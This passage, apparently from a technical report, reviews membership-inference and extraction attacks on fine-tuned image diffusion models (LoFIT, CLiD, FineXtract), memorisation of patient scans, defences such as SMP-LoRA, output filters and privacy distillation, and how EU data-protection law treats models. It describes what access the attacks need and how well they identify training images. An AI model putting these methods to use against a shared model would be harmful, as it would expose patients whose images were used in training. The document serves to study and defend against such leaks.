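| Prediction with another caption | (1.3, −0.3) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Shift δ | (0, −0.9) | (0, 0.3) |
| Loss with the other caption | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| v | −0.4 | 0 |

Both images have the same plain loss and the same gap as measured by CLiD, 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. But moving the unused image's prediction by 0.4 towards the other caption's prediction would reduce its error to (0.3, 0) and its loss to 0.09. The other caption's loss is higher because its prediction is 0.9 away, which overshoots. For the training image, any movement towards the other caption's prediction raises the loss.

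Real training images are closer to the lowest point than unused images are, though not quite at it. The median distance was 3.6 times as large for unused images as for training images on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, and 5.5 times as large on COCO.

The direction also explains why LoFIT does better than a loss gap. The gap equals 2(r · δ) + ‖δ‖², so it mixes the direction with the size of the shift. On Flickr30k, the size alone gave an AUROC of 0.503, close to chance. On the same predictions, the raw gap gave 0.813 and LoFIT gave 0.935.

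### Results on tuned models

Cha and colleagues tuned all the denoiser's weights in three versions of Stable Diffusion. They trained on 10,000 images from Flickr30k, 2,500 from COCO or 416 Pokémon drawings, and held back about as many from the same collection for comparison. The alternative captions were an empty caption, captions of other images and, for these models, rewrites by a language model. The table gives results for two of the versions and shows the better of two CLiD variants.

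| Model and images | AUROC, plain loss | AUROC, CLiD | AUROC, LoFIT | Training images LoFIT finds at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Flickr30k | 0.524 | 0.718 | 0.935 | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, COCO | 0.527 | 0.751 | 0.954 | 48% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Pokémon | 0.576 | 0.695 | 0.896 | 27% |
| SDXL, Flickr30k | 0.514 | 0.880 | 0.978 | 72% |
| SDXL, COCO | 0.516 | 0.836 | 0.969 | 63% |
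| SDXL, Pokémon | 0.530 | 0.804 | 0.883 | 35% |

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, plain loss detects only 1 to 3% of the training images at the same false-positive rate, and CLiD 6 to 7%. Results on version 2.1 are somewhat lower, with LoFIT's AUROC between 0.812 and 0.894.

Plain loss gives AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on the v1.4 models, so an auditor who relied on it might reasonably have passed them. With LoFIT, however, an attacker could identify about 4,500 of the 10,000 Flickr30k images from the same weights. A model that withstands today's attacks, including LoFIT, may still be vulnerable to better ones later, and the client can't withdraw it once others have downloaded it.

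Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most flags can be wrong if an attacker tests many images and few of them were used for tuning. Suppose a skin-check app holds 10,000 photographs and the clinic trained on 30 of them. At the Flickr30k rates for v1.4, the app's owner would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 100, so a flagged photograph would have only a 12% chance of being in the clinic's set. If the attacker already had reason to think a photograph had a 50% chance of being in the set, a flag would raise that to 98%. The danger is therefore greatest for a patient who somebody already suspects was treated at the clinic.

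The batch sizes and step counts imply 32 passes through the Flickr30k images, 102 through COCO and 123 through Pokémon. That is long but not extreme, since the models that FineXtract attacked had at least 200. The number of passes alone doesn't determine how much leaks, because the Pokémon models had the most passes and usually the lowest AUROC. They also had only 200 weight updates, against 20,000 for Flickr30k.

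Longer training makes the attack stronger. With a smaller set of alternative captions, LoFIT found 35% of the Flickr30k images after 20,000 steps and 88% after 40,000, when its AUROC was 0.994. Plain loss remained weak throughout, so an auditor relying on it would have had little warning that more training was exposing most of the collection.

### Why pretraining exposes less

LoFIT is much worse at detecting images from Stable Diffusion's original training set. Cha and colleagues tested it on the untuned version 1.5, using 6,400 of those images and 6,400 from a later web crawl. LoFIT reached an AUROC of 0.602 and found 10% of the training images at a 5% false positive rate, only twice as many as guessing would.

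Plain loss does not show this contrast. Its AUROC is 0.527 on the pretrained model and 0.524 on the v1.4 model tuned on Flickr30k, so judging by loss alone would suggest that tuning is no riskier than pretraining.

Even 0.602 may overstate the leak from pretraining. The two sets of web images differ in ways unrelated to training, including how well their captions fit. A score based only on caption fit, with no access to the generator, initially separated them with an AUROC of 0.668. Cha and colleagues therefore selected images so that caption fit was similar in both sets, which lowered this AUROC to 0.503, but other differences may remain. The tuning experiments largely avoid this problem because they split each collection at random.

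Repetition probably explains the contrast. Pretraining covers hundreds of millions of images or more and probably shows the model most of them only a few times, whereas tuning shows it the same few hundred or few thousand images dozens of times each. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the images and alternative captions also differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of about 0.3 or more. A clinic therefore can't infer much about its own tuned version from the good record of a large public generator.

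Tuning doesn't always expose images so clearly. Cha and colleagues also tuned two video generators for 200 steps on the same collection of animated clips. LoFIT's AUROC was 0.948 on CogVideoX-2b but only 0.610 on Wan2.1.

### What the attacker needs

LoFIT runs the v1.4 denoiser between 752 and 2,064 times per image. Generating a picture in 50 steps with guidance takes 100 runs, so testing one photograph takes about as much computation as generating 8 to 21 pictures. A version that uses only the empty caption for comparison needs fewer runs and works nearly as well. On Flickr30k, it gave an AUROC of 0.900 with 96 runs and 0.834 with 15, compared with 0.767 for the best variant of CLiD with 15 runs.

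The attacker must be able to choose the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption, and see the predicted noise. A website that returns only finished pictures doesn't allow this, but downloading the model does. LoFIT is formally a grey-box attack because it never inspects the weights or computes gradients. Zhai and colleagues point out that grey-box and white-box attacks have nearly the same requirements in most real situations.

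Restricting users to finished pictures isn't a complete defence either. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, Pang and Wang report an AUROC of 0.95 with that access alone. The attack by Lian and colleagues needs only control over the starting noise and the prompt.

LoFIT works best with the original caption. When Cha and colleagues replaced the captions with ones another model wrote from the images, the AUROC on v1.4 fell to between 0.62 and 0.67. They used the empty caption and captions of other images for comparison. CLiD has the same weakness. *No Caption, No Problem* (2026) reports that machine-written captions lowered CLiD's success on Pokémon by nearly 29%, and proposes an attack that replaces the caption with a substitute fitted to the image.

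Keeping the captions secret offers only limited protection. Cha and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding random noise to the embedding of the machine-written caption instead of writing alternative captions. At the best noise strength they tried, the AUROC was 0.842 on Flickr30k, 0.904 on COCO and 0.802 on Pokémon. The method requires direct control over the caption's embedding, which anyone with the model has.

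None of these experiments covers a clinic that gives 100 photographs the same caption. LoFIT might be weaker with a shared caption because it relies on the link between an image and its own caption, but random noise worked, which suggests that a distinctive caption isn't essential.

### Recognising a collection but not a person

Some attacks can reveal where a model's training images came from without identifying any individual image. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models*, Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 1,120 staff portraits from the website of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). Their attacker has only black-box access to the model.

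The attacker generates 2,500 faces from this model with the prompt "a dtu headshot", and another 2,500 from a model tuned on portraits from Aalborg University. The attacker trains a ResNet-18 classifier to distinguish the two sets of synthetic faces, then runs it on real portraits. If a portrait resembles the DTU model's output, the attacker treats that as evidence that it was used for tuning.

The classifier distinguished DTU training portraits from unused Aalborg portraits with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86, depending on how long the target model had trained. Even 50 training passes were enough to reach 0.86. When both sets of real portraits came from DTU and differed only in whether the model had trained on them, the AUROC fell to 0.53. The classifier had learned to recognise DTU portraits in general, perhaps from their backgrounds or lighting. Holme and colleagues conclude that the attack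 works on a whole dataset but not on individual images.

Part of the higher figure doesn't come from the tuned DTU model. The classifier still reached 0.66 when it was trained with faces from ordinary Stable Diffusion instead of that model's output. It had evidently learned to recognise Aalborg portraits and rule them out.

The attack would suit a university that suspects someone of tuning a model on its staff portraits. It remained effective, with an AUROC of 0.83, when the model's owner mixed in an equal number of other faces. A visible logo in the corner of every training portrait raised the AUROC to 1.00, while an almost invisible one made no difference. A ruler or camera label that appears in all of a clinic's photographs might have a similar effect and reveal which clinic the photographs came from.

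For a patient, an AUROC of 0.53 is reassuring only about this attack. LoFIT also compares training images with unused images from the same collection, and it separates them well. The face study shows why using the same collection matters. If the comparison portraits came from another university, a difference in style between the collections could be mistaken for evidence about a person.

### Training against a simulated attacker

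While tuning the model, a client can also try to make membership harder to detect. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation Against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, train LoRA weights against a simulated attacker, a small network h that receives the model's loss on an image and outputs the probability that the image is in the training set. The attacker's gain G is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. A perfect attacker has G = 0, and one that always outputs 50% has G = −0.69.

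Their first version, MP-LoRA, is a contest between the two networks. At each step, h changes to raise G, and then the LoRA matrices A and B change to lower the ordinary training loss L plus a multiple of that gain:

min over A, B of [ L + λ · max over h of G ]

The number λ sets how much weight privacy gets relative to learning the images. This version stopped the attack on a model tuned on Pokémon drawings, cutting the attacker's success rate from 82% to 52%, where random guessing would give 50%. But it also ruined the pictures, raising their FID (a distance from the real images, where lower is better) from 0.20 to 2.10.

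Luo and colleagues blame unstable training. The gradient of G fluctuated more than twice as much as the gradient of L, so the privacy term kept disrupting the learning of the images. They also measured the curvature of the combined loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change. Training is easier when high curvature occurs only where the gradient is large, because the gradient's size then indicates where curvature may be high. In MP-LoRA, curvature and gradient size were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

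The stable version, SMP-LoRA, replaces the sum with a ratio:

min over A, B of [ L / (1 − λ · max over h of G) ]

(A tiny constant in the denominator keeps the calculation stable.) G is never positive, so the denominator is at least 1. Fooling the attacker makes G more negative, which enlarges the denominator and lowers the ratio. The gradient of the ratio is

∇L / (1 − λG) + λ∇G · L / (1 − λG)²

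In the sum, λ∇G has its full strength, but here it is multiplied by L / (1 − λG)², which is small when the loss is small and shrinks further when the attacker is badly wrong. This factor averaged 0.002 during training on Pokémon and never exceeded 0.037. The correlation between gradient and curvature rose to 0.76. These measurements are better evidence than the accompanying proof, which shows only that one bound on MP-LoRA's curvature doesn't depend on its gradient.

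To evaluate the defence, Luo and colleagues trained a new attacker for each finished model, using half of the training images and an equal number of unused ones, all correctly labelled. The attacker then classified the remaining images. All the models used Stable Diffusion v1.5. The last two columns give the share of training images the attacker identified at a 5% false positive rate.

| Training images | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, SMP-LoRA | Found, LoRA | Found, SMP-LoRA |
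|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Pokémon drawings | 82% | 52% | 4% | 4% |
| 100 celebrity faces | 92% | 56% | 81% | 17% |
| 400 celebrity faces | 88% | 49% | 67% | 2% |
| 2,000 celebrity faces | 93% | 52% | 86% | 2% |
| 1,500 animal faces | 88% | 56% | 85% | 12% |
| 2,000 COCO photographs | 80% | 46% | 69% | 4% |

The defence brings the attack close to guessing in most rows. It is weakest on the smallest set, the 100 faces, where the attacker still finds more than three times as many tuning images as by guessing. On Pokémon, the attack did no better than guessing at this false-positive rate even without the defence, so the benefit appears only in the overall success rate.

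The undefended LoRA models look far more exposed to attacks using plain loss than the models that Cha and colleagues tuned, probably mainly because Luo and colleagues trained for 400 passes and gave the attacker many labelled examples. Zhai and colleagues consider such heavy training unrealistic. A client who trained for less time would leak less to these attacks even without the defence, so the defence might help less.

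### The price of the defence

SMP-LoRA reduces image quality somewhat. FID rose from 0.20 to 0.32 on Pokémon, which is much better than MP-LoRA's 2.10, and from 0.52 to 0.60 on the 400 faces. On COCO it nearly doubled, from 0.37 to 0.72. In the extended version of the paper (2024), Luo and colleagues applied the same objective to full fine-tuning and DreamBooth. Attack success fell from about 80% to 55% with full fine-tuning and 56% with DreamBooth, but FID rose sixfold and nearly threefold, respectively.

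The simulated attacker also has to be trained on images not used for tuning, half as many as the client tunes on. To protect a model tuned on 300 photographs, the clinic would have to find 150 similar ones or give up part of its training set. The extra training time is minor by comparison, as training on the Pokémon images took about 20 hours instead of 16.

The client must also choose λ. Luo and colleagues offer no rule for this and settled on 0.05 by trial. At 0.01, the attack on the 100 faces succeeded 78% of the time, while larger values generally made the pictures worse.

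### Whether it would stop newer attacks

SMP-LoRA trains against an attacker who sees only the loss. Luo and colleagues tried two other attacks on the Pokémon model. The first compares a real image with a picture generated from its caption, and its success rate fell from 72% to 55%. The second uses the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, and its success rate fell from 92% to 64%, which is still clearly better than guessing. Anyone who downloads the weights could run this second attack.

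The SMP-LoRA paper left out attacks that query only the denoiser, arguing that they are weaker than the gradient attack. That ranking was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't cover attacks that compare captions. Wei and colleagues' survey lists SMP-LoRA as effective, but this repeats the original result. There appears to be no published test of SMP-LoRA against CLiD, LoFIT or the other recent attacks.

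There is good reason to doubt that SMP-LoRA would stop LoFIT. SMP-LoRA makes the losses on training and unused images look alike, but in the models that Cha and colleagues tuned without any defence, those losses already looked alike and LoFIT could still tell the images apart. However, SMP-LoRA also discourages the model from fitting its training images too closely, which might weaken the signal that LoFIT uses. Only an experiment could show whether it does, and a client could run one on its own model with unused photographs that the simulated attacker hasn't trained on.

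## Models trained on medical images, and screening out the copies

Most of the attacks so far targeted models of everyday photographs, drawings or famous faces. Scans of one body part look much more alike, and a hospital usually has fewer of them, so copying might be more common and harder to recognise. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) trained models on four collections of patient images and searched the output to find out how common copies were.

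The smallest collection held 242 three-dimensional CT images of plaques in the coronary arteries, taken from 51 patients at a hospital in Mannheim. The other three were public sets of knee MRI, brain MRI and chest X-rays. Dar and colleagues trained a separate model on each collection. The models are unconditional, meaning they take no prompt and generate another scan of the same kind. The paper mentions no pretrained weights, so the models apparently started from scratch, whereas a clinic that tunes Stable Diffusion starts from a pretrained model.

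### Recognising a copied scan

A pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss a copy that the model has rotated by a few degrees. Dar and colleagues therefore trained a second network to summarise each scan as a short vector. The network learns to give similar vectors to a scan and its flipped, rotated or slightly brighter versions, and dissimilar vectors to different scans. Two scans count as similar if their vectors correlate strongly.

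To set the threshold, they paired each training scan with the most similar scan that the generator had never seen, and chose a similarity value that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. A training scan counts as memorised if its similarity to any generated scan exceeds that threshold. Each model generated as many scans as it had trained on. The table gives results in per cent for models built with MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging. "Augmented" models trained on scans that the researchers randomly flipped and rotated by up to 5 degrees.

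| Collection | Training scans | Memorised | Memorised, augmented | Generated scans that are copies | Copies, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 40.5 | 36.0 | 83.1 | 76.3 |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2 | 27.1 | 87.4 | 61.5 |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8 | 6.3 | 51.0 | 6.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6 | 5.6 | 54.5 | 7.3 |

A second system, tested on the three 3D collections, gave broadly similar rates. On average across all seven models without augmentation, 37.2% of the training scans were memorised and 68.7% of the generated scans were copies. The 37.2% is a share of scans, though the abstract describes it as a share of "patient data". The share of patients with at least one memorised scan could be higher, since most collections include several scans of some patients.

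Some of these matches are chance resemblances. When Dar and colleagues ran the same search for X-rays that the model had not trained on, 5.9% of them counted as "memorised". The augmented X-ray model's rate of 5.6% is no higher, so it may have memorised almost nothing. For the coronary and knee scans, the generated set is four times as large as the set of unused scans used to set the threshold. Up to about 19% of the training scans could therefore match by chance, but the measured rates are more than twice that.

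Two radiologists also reviewed samples of the detected copies. Of 25 coronary copies, each radiologist rejected only one, and they judged 16 and 22 to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast. The X-ray copies matched less closely. Of 50, each radiologist rejected 6, and they judged only 6 and 13 to be exact. The rest differed in details such as small vessels or foreign objects. The detected copies therefore vary in how closely they match the originals, but one without the small vessels may still identify the patient.

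Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, doubt that general copy detectors are suitable for medical images. SSCD was trained on everyday photographs and may overlook anatomical details that distinguish one patient from another. Their own detector is designed for brain MRI slices and learns vectors whose similarity approximates SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, without requiring the scans to line up exactly. On their benchmark, its score for sorting pairs correctly was 33 percentage points above existing detectors on average, and 46 points above when the scans were shifted or distorted.

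### Training length, collection size and augmentation

The number of memorised scans rose with training in every collection. FID, the usual measure of quality, was little help in detecting this, and training longer to improve it would mostly have added copies. On the X-rays, FID stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, while the main model trained for 200,000. On two of the 3D collections, it rose and fell with no clear pattern.

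The 3D models trained for about 150,000 steps of 20 scans each, or roughly 12,400 passes through the coronary scans and 3,000 through the brain scans. The LoFIT experiments used 32 to 123 passes. A client who tunes a generator for a few dozen passes is unlikely to see the rates in the table.

Dar and colleagues found that X-ray models trained on more scans memorised a smaller share of them but a larger number. They trained models on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images, with 3,000 passes through each set. The share memorised fell from about 54% to 33% and then 17.7%, while the number rose from 2,700 to 3,300 and then 3,500. A hospital that adds patients to its collection therefore lowers the risk for each of them, though more people may be exposed in total. When the number of training steps was fixed instead, so that larger sets got fewer passes, the model trained on 20,000 X-rays memorised only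 5.7%. This fits the experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues on faces, where copying began later with larger training sets.

Augmentation helped much more with brain scans and X-rays than with coronary scans. Dar and colleagues think the brain result may be partly an artefact, because the augmented model's scans looked unrealistic. The X-ray copies that remained had lost some detail. A wire visible in several originals was missing, and the letter "L" that marks the patient's left side was blurred. The coronary collection is the closest in size to the clinic's 300 skin photographs, and augmentation made little difference there.

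Smaller networks memorised less in every collection except the coronary one, where even the smallest had more than enough capacity for the 242 scans. Other kinds of generator did not always memorise less than diffusion models. On the X-rays, a generative adversarial network (an older design that trains a generator against a critic) produced images nearly as good as the diffusion model's and no real copies. But a transformer-based generator memorised 40 to 58% of the 3D scans, more than either diffusion system.

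The journal version, *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), appeared online in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2025 and in print in March 2026. It reaches the same conclusions as the earlier version about augmentation, network size, collection size and overtraining.

### Does it happen in tuned generators?

Fernandez, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison between tuning and training from scratch in *Privacy Distillation*, using chest X-rays and radiology reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from a Boston hospital. They tested for re-identification, which is a broader test than looking for copies. A network trained to tell whether two X-rays show the same patient compared each generated X-ray with a real one. On real pairs, the network was right 99.16% of the time.

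With reports as prompts, it matched 2.2% of the X-rays from a tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 to the patient whose report had served as the prompt, and 1.5% of those from a model trained from scratch. Without prompts, the order reversed, with 3.4% for the tuned model and 5.7% for the other. So neither starting point was consistently safer. (The rates without prompts aren't comparable with the rest, because there the researchers first searched the whole training set for the closest X-ray.)

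In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer generators. They tuned nine public models on 237,388 X-rays from the same collection, with 20 passes through the data. For each of 2,000 training X-rays, they generated ten images from its report and kept the highest re-identification score. With full fine-tuning, 20 to 25% of these X-rays had at least one high-scoring image, compared with 10 to 12% with LoRA.

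These percentages count the best of ten attempts, so they are roughly compatible with the much lower ones that Fernandez and colleagues report, although the networks and thresholds differ. If each attempt succeeds 2.2% of the time, ten attempts produce at least one success about 20% of the time.

*CheXGenBench* suggests that LoRA models leak less because they have less capacity to memorise. Another possible reason is that the three LoRA models followed their prompts very badly, with text-alignment scores of 0.04 to 0.12, compared with about 0.70 for the two best fully tuned models. An X-ray that doesn't match the report is less likely to resemble the patient the report describes, even if the model has memorised that patient's image.

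The benchmark also scored pairs of real X-rays from the same patient, which averaged 0.59. Synthetic X-rays from several models came close, averaging 0.55 to 0.57. Dutt and colleagues conclude that an average synthetic X-ray carries about the same risk as a real one. That seems too strong, because the synthetic averages again use the best of ten, and the comparison lacks a score for real X-rays of two different patients. If that score were 0.5, a synthetic score of 0.55 would be little evidence of risk.

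In *MemControl*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tuned the entire denoiser of Stable Diffusion v1.5 on about 110,000 X-rays. For some prompts, the model produced nearly the same picture from different starting noise, and even copied stray marks from the original X-ray. Only a small fraction of the training images were reproduced this way. Tuning fewer weights reduced the problem, and they propose an automatic search for which layers to tune. In one case, the search selected 0.019% of the model's weights.

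*The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) looked for the words in MIMIC-CXR captions that trigger copying of training images. The strongest triggers were the placeholders that replace names and dates when a hospital removes identifying details from a report. Presumably they act as distinctive labels that the model can associate with a picture. A client could delete them from its captions before tuning.

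Other tuned models show no sign of copying. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for tuning generators on several kinds of medical image, compared every generated image with every training image. No pair had an SSIM above 0.95, even for the smallest collection, which had 454 images. That limit is strict, and SSIM drops quickly when a copy is slightly shifted, so the check could miss many copies. More reassuringly, the generated images were about as close to unused test images as to training images, as one would expect if the model had learned the general look of the data. But that comparison may not reveal a small number of copies.

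On this evidence, tuned medical generators copy patients' images, though probably much less often than the models Dar and colleagues trained for thousands of passes.

### A filter for eye photographs

If a generator sometimes copies its training images, the obvious remedy is to remove the copies before anyone outside sees the output. Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag built a system that does this at Jena University Hospital and described it in *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis* (*PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026). The system generates close-up photographs of eyes, in which the iris pattern can identify a person much as a fingerprint does.

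In one study, researchers tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 2,000 photographs drawn at random from a public collection of 4,210 pictures of 704 students. Their method resembles DreamBooth, including its prior preservation loss, but each invented word stands for a group instead of one subject. For example, "iFL" means a woman's left eye. Because hundreds of people share each word, the model should be less likely to tie a word to one of them.

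Every generated image then goes through a filter called the Cone of Privacy. An image classifier already trained on public photographs turns it into a vector, and the filter measures its distance to the vectors of the real photographs. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest real photograph and d_l the distance to the l-th nearest. The image passes if

d_l ≤ (1 + r) · d₁

and the filter rejects it otherwise. Uschmann and colleagues settled on l = 60 and r = 0.17, so at least 60 real photographs must be nearly as close as the closest one.

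Suppose the photograph nearest to a generated image is at a distance of 0.20. The image passes if the 60th nearest is within 0.234. Someone trying to trace the image to a person would then have about 60 photographs that fit almost equally well. For a near-copy at a distance of 0.01 to pass, the other 59 photographs would have to lie within 0.0117. This practically never happens, so the filter rejects the near-copy.

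Earlier filters, including the one in *Privacy Distillation*, use a fixed threshold. Uschmann and colleagues object that this treats an image that resembles many others the same as one that resembles a single person. Their rule accounts for those similar images. It also doesn't require training a network on several images of each patient, which a hospital may not have.

But the rule counts photographs, not people. The reference set had one photograph of each eye, so 60 photographs could belong to as few as 30 students. This also meant it lacked many of the photographs used for tuning. If the model copied one of those, the filter could detect the copy only by matching it to a different photograph of the same eye.

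### What the 97% measures

The abstract reports a "privacy threat detection rate above 97%". The threats in this test were altered real photographs, not generated images. Uschmann and colleagues rotated, flipped or cropped the photographs in the reference set and ran the results through the filter. It should reject nearly all of them, because an altered photograph of a person still shows that person. With l = 60 and r = 0.17, it rejected more than 97%.

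This shows that the filter recognises simple alterations of a picture it already holds. The test was easier because the filter stores eight rotated and enlarged versions of each photograph as well as the original. The researchers also used the same test to choose l and r, so they measured the 97% on the photographs they used for calibration. When a generator copies a photograph, it usually redraws it, perhaps with the same iris under different eyelids, rather than rotating it. The collection has about three photographs of each eye, so the researchers could have run a harder and more relevant test using a second photograph of the same eye.

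The figure also leaves out false alarms, so a filter that rejected everything would score 100%. This one rejected 1,348 of 2,000 generated images, or 67%, and most of those are probably not copies. The model had passed through the tuning photographs only once, at a low learning rate, which gave it little chance to memorise them. So the rejection rate mainly reflects how often a generated eye happens to lie closer to one photograph than to the rest. Running images from the untuned Stable Diffusion through the filter would have given a useful baseline.

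### Safer images look less like the real ones

Uschmann and colleagues used FID to compare each group of generated images with the real photographs. The score was 57.1 for all 2,000 images, 51.3 for those the filter rejected and 82.6 for the 652 it kept. The higher score means the kept images are less realistic as a group, or less varied, since FID responds to both. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between realism and privacy, and warn that a very low FID can be a sign of poor anonymisation.

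Some trade-off like this is unavoidable, because images that differ from the real photographs can't match them perfectly. But the size of the gap may be misleading, because FID tends to be higher for smaller sets and there are half as many kept images as rejected ones. The guidance scale also affects the comparison. The researchers generated images at ten settings and found that those made at settings above 10 looked too colourful to be biologically plausible. The filter rejected relatively few of these, because some don't look much like anybody's eye. It rejected only 44% at the highest setting, compared with 82% at a setting of 5, so images from the two highest settings make up 29% of the kept set but only 20% of the total.

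A small survey suggests that the images are good enough for some purposes. Optometry students who saw images made at the lowest guidance setting rated them suitable for teaching about 85% of the time. The 24 participants could barely tell real images from synthetic ones, and they did no better than chance at picking the real photograph closest to a synthetic one. This could mean that the images are hard to trace or, as Uschmann and colleagues acknowledge, that the filter measures closeness differently from how people judge it.

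The filter would remove most generated images of conditions that are rare in the dermatology clinic's collection. Sixty photographs are a fifth of that collection, and if only two show dermatofibromas, a realistic picture of one would rarely have 60 near neighbours. The filter would protect those two patients mostly by removing their condition from the output. The clinic could lower l, but then an image could pass while resembling fewer patients.

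### Why a filter can't protect a shared model

The Jena system runs inside the hospital. Users send a prompt and receive an image only if it passes screening. Uschmann and colleagues insist that the tuned model must never leave the hospital.

The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can skip it, as they can any other safeguard applied during generation. They can also run attacks that don't depend on ordinary output, such as FineXtract and LoFIT. A model whose filtered output contains no copies could still be vulnerable to both. Even a recipient who wanted to use the filter would need the vectors of the real photographs, and a hospital would be unwise to hand those over.

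Even a service that keeps the model in-house can reveal whether a photograph was used in training if it answers unlimited requests. The filter leaves a gap in the output around each isolated training photograph, so someone who already has a patient's photograph could generate many images and check for a gap around it. Uschmann and colleagues didn't test this, and it would probably take a great many images, but releasing a fixed batch would be safer than running an open service.

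### Training a second model on the screened images

*Privacy Distillation* describes a method for a hospital that wants to share a model. The hospital first tunes a generator on the real X-rays. It then generates ten images for each of the roughly 41,000 training reports and discards any that the re-identification network matches to the real patient. For each report, it keeps the remaining image that best fits the text. It trains a second generator on only these images and shares only that one. The second generator can therefore learn about a patient's real X-ray only from images that passed the filter.

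Fernandez and colleagues compared the two models' output, and also trained a classifier on each to detect five conditions such as an enlarged heart.

| Classifier's training images | Images matched to a patient | Classifier's AUROC on real X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | Not applicable | 0.863 |
| From the first model | 4.24% | 0.830 |
| From the second model | 1.34% | 0.810 |

Matches fall by two-thirds, and the classifier loses two points on top of what it had already lost by training on synthetic images. That is a good trade-off if matches are a fair measure of the risk. Most of the remaining 1.34% could be errors rather than real leaks, because the network makes mistakes on 0.84% of real pairs.

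However, the filter and the final test rely on the same network, so both would miss any resemblance that it can't detect. The second model was trained on images selected because they passed that network's check. The filter also compares each image only with the X-ray that belongs to its prompt. If the first model is given one patient's report and reproduces another patient's X-ray, the filter won't keep the copy out of the second training set.

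Captions can also leak patient information. The second model trains on synthetic images but real reports, on the assumption that the text identifies nobody. FineXtract showed that an attacker can recover some captions from a tuned model's weights. A short phrase like "no acute findings" does no harm, but an unusual combination of conditions might identify a patient.

Fernandez and colleagues didn't run a membership test on the second model. It should resist such a test better than the first model, because it learned anything it knows about a particular X-ray indirectly, but how much better is unknown. The procedure provides no formal guarantee.

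They also found that the re-identification rate was lowest for a model tuned on only 1% of the data, about 400 X-rays, which is the opposite of what Dar and colleagues found. They attribute this to matches clustering in certain conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, that were rarer in the small sample. They suspect the filter removes unusual cases for the same reason, which would account for part of the classifier's loss.

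### Who is most exposed

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, shows that average privacy risks can hide large differences between patients. According to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the team ran membership inference attacks on models trained on seven medical datasets, including images, electrocardiograms and health records. Two of the datasets contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays respectively, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

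The attacks failed for most patients but succeeded almost every time for some, in models that would have counted as safe on average under earlier assessments. The attacker needs access to the model, the patient's record and the means to train comparison models on similar data.

The models made predictions rather than generating images. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), a follow-up study, explains that the attack works because the probability a model assigns to a record shifts substantially if that record was in its training data. An image generator doesn't assign probabilities to diagnoses, so the success rates don't apply to a tuned Stable Diffusion model.

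The pattern of who is exposed may apply here too. Nature Asia lists people with rare diseases, people from a minority racial group or socioeconomic status, and people of the gender less common in the data. *AI 학습 의료 데이터, 사이버 공격에 전방위 취약*, a Korean news report (정, 2026), mentions images of benign tumours and dense breast tissue as examples of distinctive data. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, reports that the number of patients at high risk also grew with the size of the model.

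Some evidence suggests that generators follow the same pattern. In *CheXGenBench*, synthetic X-rays that showed disease had higher re-identification scores than healthy ones. Dar and colleagues also suspect that models memorise rare cases more readily, though their experiments don't test this. The clinic's patients with dermatofibromas, or with a skin tone that few of the others share, would then be at greater risk. An attack that finds only 5% of the training photographs could still be serious for the patients in them if it finds the same 5% every time.

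The Cone of Privacy has an advantage here, since it is strictest with images that resemble one isolated photograph. But it protects only the images the hospital releases. If the hospital shares the model itself, the *Nature* study recommends measuring the risk for each patient first. For a generator, that would mean tuning it many times on different subsets of the photographs and recording how well an attack recognises each one. This takes a lot of computation, but it would be feasible with 300 photographs and a LoRA adapter.

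The follow-up study, also of predictive models, found that training on a patient's old records shifted the model's predictions for that patient's future records, even when their health had changed. The predictions partly reflect who the patient is instead of the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis even without an attacker.

### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data that a European clinic shares, but not to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, information counts as anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and available technology.

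The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, even if nobody designed it to reveal that data. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators decide case by case, and the opinion lists resistance to membership inference, reconstruction and similar attacks among the evidence they may consider.

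The EU Court of Justice ruled on a related question in September 2025, in case C-413/23 P. An EU banking authority had replaced people's names with codes and passed their comments to a consulting firm that didn't have the key. The Court held that such data is personal for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people. The data remained personal for the authority, which had the key, and its duty to disclose the recipients to those people didn't depend on whether the consultants could identify them.

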